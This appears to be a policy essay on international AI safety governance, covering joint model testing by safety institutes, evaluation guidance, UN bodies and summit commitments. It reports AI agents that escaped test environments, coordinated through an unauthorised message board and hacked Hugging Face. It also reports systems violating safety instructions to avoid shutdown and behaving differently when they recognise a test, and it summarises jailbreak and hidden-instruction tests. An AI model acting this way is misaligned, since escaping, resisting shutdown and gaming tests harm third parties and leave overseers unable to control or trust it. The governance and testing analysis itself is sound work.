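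In the pilot, the three institutes gave the same model the same school maths problems, but their scores differed by more than five percentage points, according to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). When they shared their code, they found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's answers and extracted the final answer in different ways. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose from 89.9 to 96.2 per cent, close to the American institute's 96.4.

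On the reading test, the model scored 82.7 for the American team, against 77.5 for Singapore and 73.3 for the UK, because the American team chose to spend more time refining its instructions and to ask the model to reason step by step. If a treaty had imposed extra duties on any model scoring above 80, this model would have faced them in the United States but not in Singapore or the UK, and all three governments could have claimed to be applying the rule honestly.

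In the second exercise, the members translated more than 6,000 prompts to test whether models' safeguards worked outside English. Vij, Chua and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages*, found that the safeguards held up slightly less well in other languages, staying within roughly 10 to 15 per cent of the English results. Protection was weakest against jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get round a model's safeguards. In some languages, including Kiswahili and Mandarin, a model would warn the user about a harmful request but then partly answer it.

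### Testing AI agents

The third exercise dealt with agents, AI systems that use tools to carry out tasks. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the exercise's two parts. In the first, led by Singapore, testers gave two models three kinds of tasks and simulated tools, such as email and file readers, so that they could watch harmful actions without causing harm.

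| Kind of task | Example | What counted as a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious request | Find a fake passport | Refusing |
| Harmless request with a hidden trap | Read a file that contains an instruction to send the user's money to a stranger | Ignoring or refusing the hidden instruction |
| Harmless request that is easy to mishandle | Post messages from a file, one of which includes a password | Leaving out the password, or asking the user first |

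The larger model passed between 33 and 57 per cent of tasks, depending on the language, and averaged about 46 per cent. The smaller model averaged about 23 per cent. The best results in the earlier conversational exercise reached 99 per cent. The two exercises used different models and tasks, so they are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large enough to suggest that safeguards built for conversation protect agents poorly.

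These pass rates reflect competence as well as safety. If an agent refused a harmless request, or failed at one because it could not use the tools, the testers could count that as a failure even though it did no damage. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30 per cent of the harmless tasks. Incompetence could also make an agent look safe. The Canadian team found that hidden instructions worked less well in Farsi than in English, probably because the agents were worse at following Farsi instructions in general. The team expected the models to become less safe in Farsi as they became more capable. A safety standard based on the pass rate alone could therefore approve a model because it was incompetent.

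The testers also tried using two other models as judges, since people cannot read every transcript in a large test. The judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15 to 41 per cent of tasks, depending on the judge and the language, and were usually more lenient. In one task, a user asked an agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one. The human reviewers called the request malicious, but the judges classed it as harmless.

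A few agents appeared to notice that the test was artificial. One filled in an official application with a fake identity, then called the task an exercise and advised using such simulations responsibly. If models behave differently when they suspect a test, a good score may be weak evidence of how they behave afterwards. More realistic tools would help but would also make tests more expensive and possibly more dangerous.

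The UK led the hacking part, which was mainly meant to find out which of the testers' choices change the result. Most of those they tried made little difference. Doubling the computing budget for each attempt or changing the instructions brought almost no extra successes. The choice of puzzles mattered most, but chance also played a part. In the easier set of 79 puzzles, there were 45 that one model solved in some attempts and failed in others, so a tester who tried each puzzle once could easily have underestimated the model.

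Faults in the tests added to the uncertainty. On the easier puzzles, a keyword search found signs of problems such as missing files in 13 per cent of one model's failures and 40 per cent of the other's. Four of ten attempts at one puzzle failed because its instructions named a file that did not exist. The report is also inconsistent about which model got worse when the testers made its answers more random. Such small errors are normal in a new field, but they are a good reason not to base a legal penalty on a single score yet.

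### Who controls a joint test

A country can take part in a joint test without being able to repeat it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the members' roles in the three exercises and found that the institutes in charge also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, translated material and checked answers in Kiswahili, but there is no record that it ran a model in any of the exercises. There is no record that Canada, a much richer country, ran one either.

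The published records cannot show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a different role. Dividing up the work saves money, but it makes the results harder to verify. If only a few institutes can run the tests, the others must either trust the results or find the money and access to repeat them. The automatic judges were least reliable in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Adan and colleagues stress that the division of control may not have caused the lower reliability, but the people best placed to notice mistakes in Kiswahili had little say over how the judges worked.

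The United States did not take part in the third exercise, although its institute had written the test software used in the hacking part. Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise. Since 2025, the network's main joint product has been written guidance.

### The 2026 guidance on automated evaluations

In July 2026 the members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science met in Seoul and released their first best-practice document, *Best Practice*. It covers automated evaluations, in which software or another AI model marks the answers, and is written for independent evaluators who use existing tests.

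Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether a new model is better at chemistry than an older one. Under the guidance, the work would go roughly as follows.

1. **Define the question.** The evaluator writes down the purpose of the test and exactly what "better at chemistry" means, including what it leaves out.
2. **Choose a test.** It should match that definition and be hard enough to separate the two models. The evaluator also considers whether either model might have seen the questions in training.
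3. **Set the conditions.** The evaluator marks both models in the same way but may give them different instructions, if the aim is to find the best that each can do.
4. **Separate practice from the final test.** With 200 questions, the evaluator might use 4 to explore the models' behaviour, 146 to refine the instructions, and 50 for the final result. Otherwise the instructions might fit those particular questions and exaggerate the model's ability.
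5. **Start small and keep records.** A short trial can reveal mistakes before the evaluator pays for a full run. Complete logs allow others to check the result.
6. **Look for errors.** The evaluator reads transcripts for signs of cheating, misunderstood questions or awareness of the test, and checks a sample of the automatic marks against human judgement. The result should come with a margin of error.

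Many of these steps address problems that arose in the joint exercises. For example, a detailed record of settings would have helped the three institutes work out sooner why their maths scores differed.

The guidance explicitly excludes the interpretation of results. If the new model scores 70 per cent, a reader can learn how reliable that figure is, but not whether a model with that much knowledge of chemistry is safe to release. In 2024 the members named common approaches to interpreting tests as one of their priorities, so they have either dropped or postponed the harder part of that aim.

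It also excludes several kinds of test that safety rules would need:

- **Safeguard tests**, which try to get round a model's protections.
- **Agent tests**, which examine what a model does when it has tools and a long task.
- **Propensity tests**, which measure how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, such as deceiving its user, and not just whether it can.
- **Human uplift studies**, which measure how much better people do with a model than with, say, an internet search.
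- **Expert assessments**, in which specialists judge whether a model can do professional work.
- **Open-world evaluations**, an emerging method outside the usual fixed tests.

A rule against models giving novices substantial help in making a biological weapon would need at least an uplift study, a safeguard test and an agreed limit. The network's guidance provides none of these. It refers readers to other organisations' advice on some of the methods, and the members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

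It was sensible to start with the easiest kind of test, because three well-funded institutes had at first disagreed about school maths. But the members are far from agreeing on how much risk is acceptable. Nobody can say what test score would be too high without an explanation of how the thing being measured could lead to real harm. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, published in February 2026, lists as unresolved whether evaluators should use such explanations, called "risk models".

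The guidance could still become part of a binding standard if a government required companies to follow it. The most obvious candidate is the European Union, which has binding AI rules and is developing technical standards to support them. The institutes would then have influenced the law without setting the level of safety it requires.

### National interests inside the network

NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says that CAISI takes part in the network to promote innovation, reflect American values and "counter authoritarian influence". It adds that CAISI will continue to advocate for US interests and for rigorous measurement.

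The United States has had considerable influence over the content of the network's technical advice. NIST noted that the early consensus reflected many of CAISI's own efforts, including a draft guide to automated tests, and the network's document then built on that guide and referred to it repeatedly. Every government pursues its interests in international bodies, and the advice does not look distorted. Keeping practice questions separate from the final test, for example, is good science in any country. American influence would be more troubling if the network began to decide which risks matter or what score is acceptable, because those choices could favour American companies. It would also be harder to persuade China to accept a standard it had no part in writing.

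### Testing by permission

The UK institute has tested many leading models before release, but only because companies let it. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the institute cannot compel companies to share a model, and that giving it that power would take new legislation.

In September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the UK institute until the US government had tested them. The stated aim was to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the models (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). An official also gave another reason: "Because they're American companies". Anthropic had already withheld its Mythos 5.1 model from the institute, the second time in a month that it had not submitted a model (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI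 and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute*).

The administration withdrew its request 17 days after it became public. Companies could again give the institute early access, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The American concern had some basis, because a government has reason to fix its own systems first when a model is good at finding software flaws. But even a short delay can defeat the purpose of pre-release testing, because companies may allow only a few weeks for it.

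Britain and the United States are close allies and founding members of the network, but membership gave Britain no right to see the models. When Iran keeps nuclear inspectors out, the IAEA can report a breach of Iran's safeguards agreement, whereas the UK institute had no comparable agreement to invoke.

A British law could make access to a model a condition of selling it in the country. This would probably work on a company that was merely reluctant, since Britain is a valuable market. It would work less well if the US government forbade the company to share the model, because the company would then have to break American law or leave the British market. Stan reports that earlier in 2026 the US government blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. Reliable foreign testing of American models therefore needs the consent of both the companies and the US government.

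### Paying for safety research together

Testing can show that a model is dangerous without showing how to make it safe. Governments could also reduce the risk by funding research into better safety methods, which every country could then use.

The network's first joint research effort was a small one on fake images, video and other synthetic content. At the launch in 2024, governments, charities and an industry-backed fund promised a little over $11 million. The charities and the fund promised more than a third of this. Another $3.8 million was to come through USAID, the American aid agency that the Trump administration closed the following year. South Korea made a longer commitment of $1.8 million a year for four years.

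In July 2025, the UK institute launched a more ambitious effort, the Alignment Project. Alignment research is the study of how to make AI systems reliably do what their developers and users intend, even when the systems become too capable for people to check all their work. The project started with about £15 million, and its partners included Canada's AI safety institute, the charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon's cloud business and Anthropic. Researchers could apply for grants of up to £1 million and for free computing power.

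By February 2026 the fund had grown to about £27 million, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the new backers, and had chosen its first 60 projects in eight countries. The research ranges from mathematical theory to practical experiments. It includes interpretability, the study of how a model works internally, and AI control, the search for ways to prevent harm even if a model is trying to cause it.

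Grants have some advantages over a new institution. Researchers can stay at their universities, funders can drop an approach that fails, and no government has to reveal secrets or accept inspectors. But some of the money and computing power comes from companies whose products the researchers study. Adan and colleagues draw on earlier work arguing that dependence on industry resources can discourage unwelcome findings even without censorship. Public funding for the projects most likely to embarrass a sponsor would reduce that danger.

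Cavanaugh and Camilleri would rather the UK institute concentrate on work that only it can do. They think it should avoid becoming a research funder, for example, because they worry about overstretching its technical staff. This is a fair objection to having the institute manage a much larger fund, but a weaker one to the fund itself, because another public agency could handle the grants while the institute's experts advised on which problems matter.

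### A CERN for AI safety

Some researchers want governments to go further and build a shared laboratory. Their usual model is CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva that 12 European countries founded in 1954. Its members share the cost of machines that few could afford alone, and scientists from around the world use them. CERN's budget is more than a billion Swiss francs a year, so it spends as much as the Alignment Project's £27 million in less than two weeks.

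The phrase "CERN for AI" covers two kinds of plan. The AI Safety Project described by Ho and colleagues would do safety research on models that companies had already built. Other plans would have a laboratory build advanced AI itself. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, has proposed a European laboratory of this second kind and estimated its cost at €30 to 35 billion over the first three years. A laboratory that builds its own models needs less cooperation from companies, but it also becomes another competitor in developing advanced AI unless others agree to stop.

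Ho and colleagues feared that a safety laboratory would do harm by drawing researchers away from companies. Whether it would depends on whom it hires. Suppose it recruits 100 people, 40 of them from AI companies, and each of those 40 becomes half as useful because they are further from the leading models. The loss is equivalent to 20 company researchers. If the other 60 come from fields such as mathematics, and each adds half as much to AI safety as a company researcher would, the gain is equivalent to 30, which leaves a net gain of 10. With 60 recruits from companies and 40 from elsewhere, there would be a net loss of 10.

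The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the laboratory should mostly train and recruit people who are new to the field, and borrow company researchers for limited periods. Joint appointments could also help if the companies did not control what the researchers published. Some researchers might do more good outside a company if their employer would otherwise move them to commercial work.

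Access to models is a harder problem. A company may fear that a shared laboratory will leak its secrets, and the events of September 2026 showed that a government may object even when the company does not. Supporters of a shared laboratory can reply that much useful research needs only models with public weights, like most of the models in the network's joint tests. Researchers can study such models more closely than they could through a company's ordinary commercial service.

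But results from weaker models may not apply to stronger ones. The agents that resisted hidden instructions in Farsi, for example, did so because they could barely follow them. The laboratory could develop methods on public models and then send small teams to test the methods on companies' computers, which would reduce the risk of leaks. It would still need a firm agreement from the companies to let the teams in.

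The third objection is that a laboratory could spread dangerous knowledge. Researchers who test safeguards discover ways to defeat them, and a technique that makes a model easier to direct can also make it more useful to a criminal or an army. CERN's founding convention bars the laboratory from military work and requires it to make its results generally available. An AI safety laboratory could not safely make all of its results available.

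A joint laboratory could publish its general methods and restrict the details. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute has argued for a similar approach to evaluation, with maximum openness about aims and methods but "selective disclosure" for sensitive material such as data on biological weapons or successful jailbreaks. Security checks and separate teams would further reduce the risk of leaks. However, each restriction would give up some of the openness that makes CERN attractive. Countries outside the laboratory might also suspect that its secret work was meant to gain an advantage, and China's absence could make that suspicion worse.

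Particle physicists have to share one enormous machine that cannot be divided, but AI researchers can use a data centre from another continent, so they could share computing power without moving to one site. A better first step would be to expand the existing grants, add shared computing power and negotiate lasting access to leading models for approved researchers. If governments could not obtain that access, a large laboratory would face the same difficulty as the UK institute did in 2026, at far greater expense.

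## The United Nations: scientific assessment and dialogue

China and nearly all developing countries are outside the network of AI safety institutes, but they belong to the United Nations. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, created two bodies on AI. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts who assess the evidence. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a yearly meeting where governments, companies and others discuss what to do. Neither can make rules, but in November 2026 the Secretary-General, António Guterres, asked governments to develop a framework that might include them.

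| | The panel and the Dialogue | The framework Guterres proposed |
|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | Nobody | Member states, if they agree to start |
| **How exact is it?** | There is none | Undecided, but "principles-based" |
| **Who checks, and with what access?** | Nobody; the panel reviews existing research | "Independent and credible" overseers, not yet named |
| **What follows a failure?** | Nothing | Undecided |

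### What the two bodies may do

The UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), the panel's founding resolution, gives it the job of "synthesizing and analysing existing research" on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI. The panel must produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year and may add shorter briefs on particular subjects. It could therefore report that a common test fails to detect dangerous models, but could not tell governments to ban the models the test missed.

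The resolution does not entitle the panel to enter a data centre, demand documents from a company or test an unreleased model. UN News (2026) describes the panel's role as "scientific rather than regulatory".

The Secretary-General recommends the members after an open call, and the Assembly appoints them for three years. The current members took office in February 2026. They serve in a personal capacity and must disclose conflicts of interest. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer, and the United States, China and Germany have two members each. One co-chair must come from a developed country and the other from a developing one. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines.

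The Dialogue meets for up to two days a year. Its subjects include safe AI systems, human rights and open-source software. Its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary of each meeting.

The Dialogue's role becomes slightly more ambitious in 2027, when the co-chairs of its second meeting, in New York, must consult governments and try to "agree on common understandings on priority areas". This is the closest the resolution comes to setting standards, though an agreed list of priorities would not specify how safe a model has to be. The results will inform a review of the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 UN agreement on digital technology. At that review, in the session that begins in September 2027, the Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the Dialogue continue on their present terms.

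The resolution also limits both bodies to non-military AI. It directs the Secretary-General to support them from existing resources and invites governments, companies and foundations to donate, provided they do so publicly. With that budget, the panel could not run a large testing programme even if it were allowed to.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote, according to its records. The new bodies' lack of authority over governments presumably helped.

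### What they have produced

The panel published its Preliminary Report on 1 July 2026, and its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the United Nations (2026). The Preliminary Report covers much more than safety, including jobs, education, culture, the environment and children's rights. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) describes it as a broad consensus and does not expect each member to endorse every point.

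The panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey their instructions, and that cases of disobedience are accumulating. In laboratory tests, some systems violated safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Leading systems are also getting better at recognising tests and giving misleading results.

The panel also described an "evidence dilemma". Governments need evidence before they make important decisions about AI, but by the time they have it, they may have missed the chance to act. The dilemma also affects the panel itself, because it can only synthesise existing research.

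Its findings on capacity are the most relevant to an international body. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. The United States has about 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's top 500 AI supercomputers, and China has 15 per cent. The institutions that could assess models independently are still "embryonic". Most governments would therefore have to rely on assessments made by others.

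In September 2026 the panel released a brief on the risk of misaligned AI agents, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. According to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), the brief's main example was a July incident in which a swarm of agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models.

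The brief appeared about two months after the incident, so the panel can work much faster than its annual reporting schedule. The brief gave every government, including those with no experts of their own, the same account of what had happened. However, the panel cannot make a company disclose such an incident, and it cannot write about one that stays secret.

A November brief covered building national capacity. According to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026), the panel argued that countries should test AI systems in their own languages, because models perform worse and can be less safe in many of them. The institutes' joint tests support this, as safeguards weakened somewhat outside English.

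The first Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and its main achievement was attendance. Guterres said that 111 of the participating countries had never before taken part in any discussion on AI, though he presumably meant specialised international talks, since every member could join the Assembly's own debates. Attendance matters if the aim is inclusion, but it does not make AI safer, and the meeting set no requirements for developers or governments to meet. Rebecca Finlay, who helped to lead the Dialogue's work on safe and secure AI, argues in *We co-led the UN’s dialogue on safe and secure AI* (2026) that the roadmap for addressing the risks already exists and that action is missing.

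### The International AI Safety Report

Before the panel was created, governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, had commissioned another international assessment of the evidence on AI, the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also leads. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the second full edition.

| | UN scientific panel | International AI Safety Report |
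|---|---|---|
| **Mandate** | A General Assembly resolution | A request from the countries at the Bletchley summit |
| **Authors** | 40 appointed members | More than 100 experts, led by Bengio |
| **Role of governments** | The Assembly appoints the members | 29 countries, the UN, the EU and the OECD each nominated an adviser |
| **Who controls the text** | The panel | The experts |
| **Subject** | Opportunities, risks and impacts of non-military AI | Capabilities, risks and safety of general-purpose AI |

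The Safety Report has a narrower subject and more authors, so it can examine technical risks in more depth. The panel has a stronger claim to speak to the whole world because every UN member had a say in creating it. Neither recommends particular policies. The panel's mandate forbids it, and Australia's government, which had an adviser on the Safety Report, says on the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' page *International AI safety report 2026* that the report does not do so either.

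Both groups also differ from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for such work. Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line. This is slow and lets them weaken the wording, but a government that has approved a sentence cannot easily dismiss it afterwards. The two AI groups can write what they think the evidence supports, and any government can ignore their reports.

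That freedom is probably right for a subject that changes every few months. But it is a drawback if the assessment is meant to change what governments believe about the danger, and so how much they value restraint, because a government that doubts the risk has not signed anything that commits it to the findings. A reasonable compromise would be to leave the text to the scientists and ask governments to reply in writing, stating which findings they reject and why.

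### The Security Council briefing

The Security Council can impose binding duties on states, as it did when it ordered Iran to halt some of its nuclear work. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States convened the second in December 2024, according to Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025). France, which held the Council's presidency in September 2026, convened the first meeting specifically about safety risks from increasingly capable AI on 23 September. According to the Center on International Cooperation, France argued that the subject belonged before the Council because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

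The speakers included Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face. Between them they asked for both monitoring and standards, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026):

- **Bengio** wanted a common definition of AI incidents, a shared system for reporting them and agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He also called for licensing of frontier AI, as Stanciuc (2026), in *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*, reports.
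- **Sam Altman of OpenAI** wanted common standards for measuring capabilities and assessing risks, and rapid reporting of incidents.
- **Dario Amodei of Anthropic** proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. He also wanted systems that would let states evaluate frontier models.

These requests differ in how much they would constrain a developer. A standard for measuring capabilities, like the institutes' guidance, need not include a limit. Amodei's ban would restrict what people do with AI but would not specify how well a model must resist misuse. A licence is the most demanding proposal because somebody would have to decide that a model is safe enough. Altman also said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe. This would be as demanding as a licence if an outsider judged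 the evidence, but much less demanding if the company did.

The governments disagreed more than the speakers did. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, warned that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also said that rapid progress was no reason to pause, Xinhua reporters Shang and Tan (2026) write in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. His statement fitted existing American policy. In June a senior State Department official had urged governments to treat AI mainly as an opportunity, in a speech that Prokerala's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026) describes as a rejection of a global framework. President Trump had just called AI oversight a "globalist scheme", Roytburg (2026) reports in *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*.

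China's ambassador, Fu Cong, took the opposite side. He called for international solidarity and cooperation, with equal weight on development and security. The News International's *UN security council hears AI warning from tech leaders* (2026) summarises his position as support for shared global governance. China does not oppose international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

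It is hard to know how much China would accept in practice. Fu's general call did not commit China to admitting inspectors or limiting its models, and China risks little by supporting UN oversight while the United States is blocking it. A specific offer, such as letting foreign experts test a Chinese model before release, would be much better evidence of what China would accept.

Other permanent members also disagreed. France wanted states to write common rules within the UN and to strengthen oversight. Russia said that each state should decide its own controls over AI, and that any dialogue should be between governments and proceed by consensus. Consensus would let any government block a decision, as the Council's five permanent members already can. The Council is unlikely to impose safety rules on AI developers soon, because the United States opposes global governance and Russia insists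 on national control.

### The Barbados summit

Two months later, on 23 November 2026, the UN and Barbados held the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety. The organisers expected about 150 participants, including an American diplomat and Chinese experts. They left out military AI and planned no negotiated agreement, according to Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026).

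The summit issued the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, which, despite its name, is mainly about building AI capacity. It urges governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI skills and infrastructure in the Global South, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also proposed shared regional pools of AI chips and urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

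Guterres went further. He asked governments to develop "within the next year" a framework for managing AI risks, "backed by independent and credible oversight", as The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026) quotes him. His request combines both roles:

| Part of the request | Role | What it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Openness about serious incidents and near misses | Monitoring | A definition of an incident, and somebody to collect reports |
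| Independent evaluation and oversight of advanced models | Monitoring | Qualified testers with access to the models |
| Shared safety measures, safeguards and standards | Standard-setting | Agreement on what developers must do |
| Common approaches to testing | Standard-setting, for procedures | Agreed methods, but not necessarily a pass mark |
| Basic transparency requirements | Standard-setting that helps monitors | A list of what developers must disclose |
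| Help for countries that need it | Neither | Money and trained people |

His envoy for technology, Amandeep Singh Gill, described the framework more modestly before the summit. "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," he said, but something that countries could use to build their own safety institutions. If so, each government could choose which "standards" to adopt, and the framework would resemble the IAEA's voluntary safety standards.

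Independent oversight is difficult to reconcile with a voluntary framework. An overseer could check only the states or companies that had volunteered, unless its job was to test models regardless of what their developers had promised. Such testing would be more useful, but it depends on access to the models. The White House briefly tried in September to delay even Britain's testing of American models, and is unlikely to give a UN body better terms.

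Incident reporting looks like the easiest part to start. Bengio and Altman both asked for it, and the United States and China had by then reached a narrow deal on AI incidents. A reporting system would not require access to unreleased models or agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

It would still need rules. If an agent left its test environment and entered another company's server without doing damage, one developer might report a serious incident, another a near miss, and a third nothing. If reporting were voluntary, the most candid developer would appear to have the worst record, and the others would learn not to report incidents. A common definition of incidents and a duty to report them would reduce that problem. Somebody would have to write both requirements, even though their purpose is monitoring.

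### What small states want

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, complained that small states often have no say in rules that affect them. An interviewer asked her whether a frontier AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off the company's models in an emergency. She said yes to both, and that the power to stop using a model should be "a condition of the sale".

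A country of fewer than 300,000 people has little chance of winning such terms alone, since a company could refuse and lose almost nothing. If a hundred governments adopted the same clause, refusing them all would be expensive. A common framework could therefore help small states, even if it were voluntary, by giving them the same demands to make.

The kill switch would let Barbados stop its own banks and ministries from using a model, but it would not stop an agent running abroad from attacking them. Only the company or its home government could do that. Small states therefore have a strong interest in rules for the countries where developers are based, but these are the rules they have least power to influence.

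They also need technical help. Gill, citing the World Bank, said high-income countries have 500 teams to respond to incidents such as cyberattacks, while low-income countries have six. A government without such a team might learn about a dangerous agent through a UN reporting system and still have nobody to disconnect the affected computers, just as a country might learn of a weakness from an ICAO audit and lack the money to fix it. Guterres has proposed a Global Fund for AI Capacity-Building to narrow the gap.

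The arguments for building countries' technical capacity and for giving them a voice in negotiations support each other. A delegation without experts can attend a negotiation but cannot easily judge whether a proposed test would work in its country's language or whether a threshold would exempt the models its citizens use. Kenya's limited role in the institutes' joint tests illustrates this difficulty.

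### Slow, or powerless?

The General Assembly decided to create the scientific panel in September 2024 and settled its terms eleven months later. By July 2026 the panel had produced only a preliminary report. The panel cites a study which found that the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete has been doubling every four to seven months. At that rate, the tasks would have become roughly 8 to 40 times longer over those 21 months. A framework that took 21 months to negotiate could therefore be out of date before anyone used it.

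Some of this delay came from setting up a new institution, which governments need to do only once. The panel's brief on agents shows that a UN body, once set up, can respond quickly if it does not need approval for each publication. Negotiated requirements take longer, which is another reason to leave their details to a technical group.

The UN's lack of power is a more serious objection than its lack of speed. The General Assembly's resolutions on such matters are recommendations, so a large majority could adopt a framework over American objections but could not oblige an American company to submit a model for testing. Guterres said that power is moving from states to a small number of companies and people, and that institutions such as the UN are "not adequately equipped" for the change. He still thinks the UN has the legitimacy to lead, as the only body that represents the whole world.

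In a video message to the summit, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, argued that companies should have to accept the principles of a recent French-led call on AI security before gaining access to markets. Governments could likewise require companies to accept a UN framework, without needing Washington's consent, but they would have to write this requirement into their own laws. The large markets would matter most, as with aviation ratings. Countries that depend on American models might also hesitate to provoke the American government.

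The timing is also awkward because Guterres leaves office at the end of December 2026, a little over a month after asking for a framework within a year. At the time of the summit, nobody had been chosen to replace him. Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues (2026), in *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI*, consider the choice of successor critical. A new Secretary-General could use the consultations already planned for the 2027 Dialogue to begin work on the framework without a new mandate from the Assembly. If those consultations produced only another list of priorities, the deadline would probably pass without a framework.

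## Summit commitments and G7 reporting by companies

Governments first tried to agree on limits for frontier AI at the AI summits, which began at Bletchley in 2023 and continued in Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). In Seoul, companies promised to define the risks they would treat as intolerable, and governments promised to work on shared thresholds for severe risk. Many of the companies have since published thresholds, but the governments have not.

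Two other schemes rely on promises. The G7 countries wrote a code of conduct for AI developers in 2023. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, publishes companies' reports on how they follow it. In September 2026 six American companies signed a self-regulation agreement with President Trump.

| | Seoul commitments | G7 code and OECD reports | US agreement of 2026 |
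|---|---|---|---|
| **Who writes the requirement?** | Each company | G7 governments, but companies decide how to meet it | Each company, within four agreed steps |
| **How exact is it?** | An outcome with the limit left blank | Eleven broad actions | Steps and dates, with no level of safety |
| **Who checks, and with what access?** | Nobody officially; researchers read what companies publish | Nobody | An auditor that the company hires |
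| **What follows a failure?** | Bad publicity | Bad publicity, if anyone notices | A report to the company's own board |

### Two promises in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024. According to the UK government, which co-hosted the summit, each company agreed to publish a framework explaining when a severe risk would be "deemed intolerable" unless the company reduced it. Each also agreed to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below its thresholds.

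That is a demanding promise about a safety outcome, but each company would choose its own thresholds, with advice from its home government "as appropriate".

The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* records that 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risk, such as the point at which a model could help someone build a biological or chemical weapon. The group, which did not include China, planned to have proposals ready for the next summit, in France.

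### What became of them

The companies' frameworks were also due by the Paris summit. By then more companies had joined, bringing the total to 20, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Twelve companies published frameworks, some only just in time, so several signatories had published nothing comparable.

The governments had no thresholds to present in Paris. About 60 countries, including China, signed a final statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, but it set no limit on risk. The United States and the United Kingdom refused to sign. The British government said the statement offered too little practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security.

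In New Delhi a year later, companies pledged to share data on how people use AI and to test models in more languages. About 90 countries and organisations endorsed a declaration, this time including the United States and Britain. Support was wider than before, but the agenda was broader and less demanding, and the shared thresholds did not reappear.

A separate meeting in Paris on 9 November 2026 partly revived the idea. Nine states, including France, Japan and the United Kingdom, and nine companies promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The framework would build on existing ones and use common technical standards. Companies would also have to comply with safety standards set or recognised by national authorities, a firmer requirement than any in the Seoul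 commitments.

However, the declaration contains no threshold, and companies need only support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The United States and China did not sign it, and neither did Google, Meta or xAI.

The Paris declaration seems to have changed slightly around the time of signing. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists transparency, incident reporting and risk management as urgent. The Dutch copy, posted a day later and listing more countries, adds verification. If the Dutch copy is the final one, the signatories strengthened the declaration by adding verification, which is where voluntary pledges are weakest, but they did not name a verifier.

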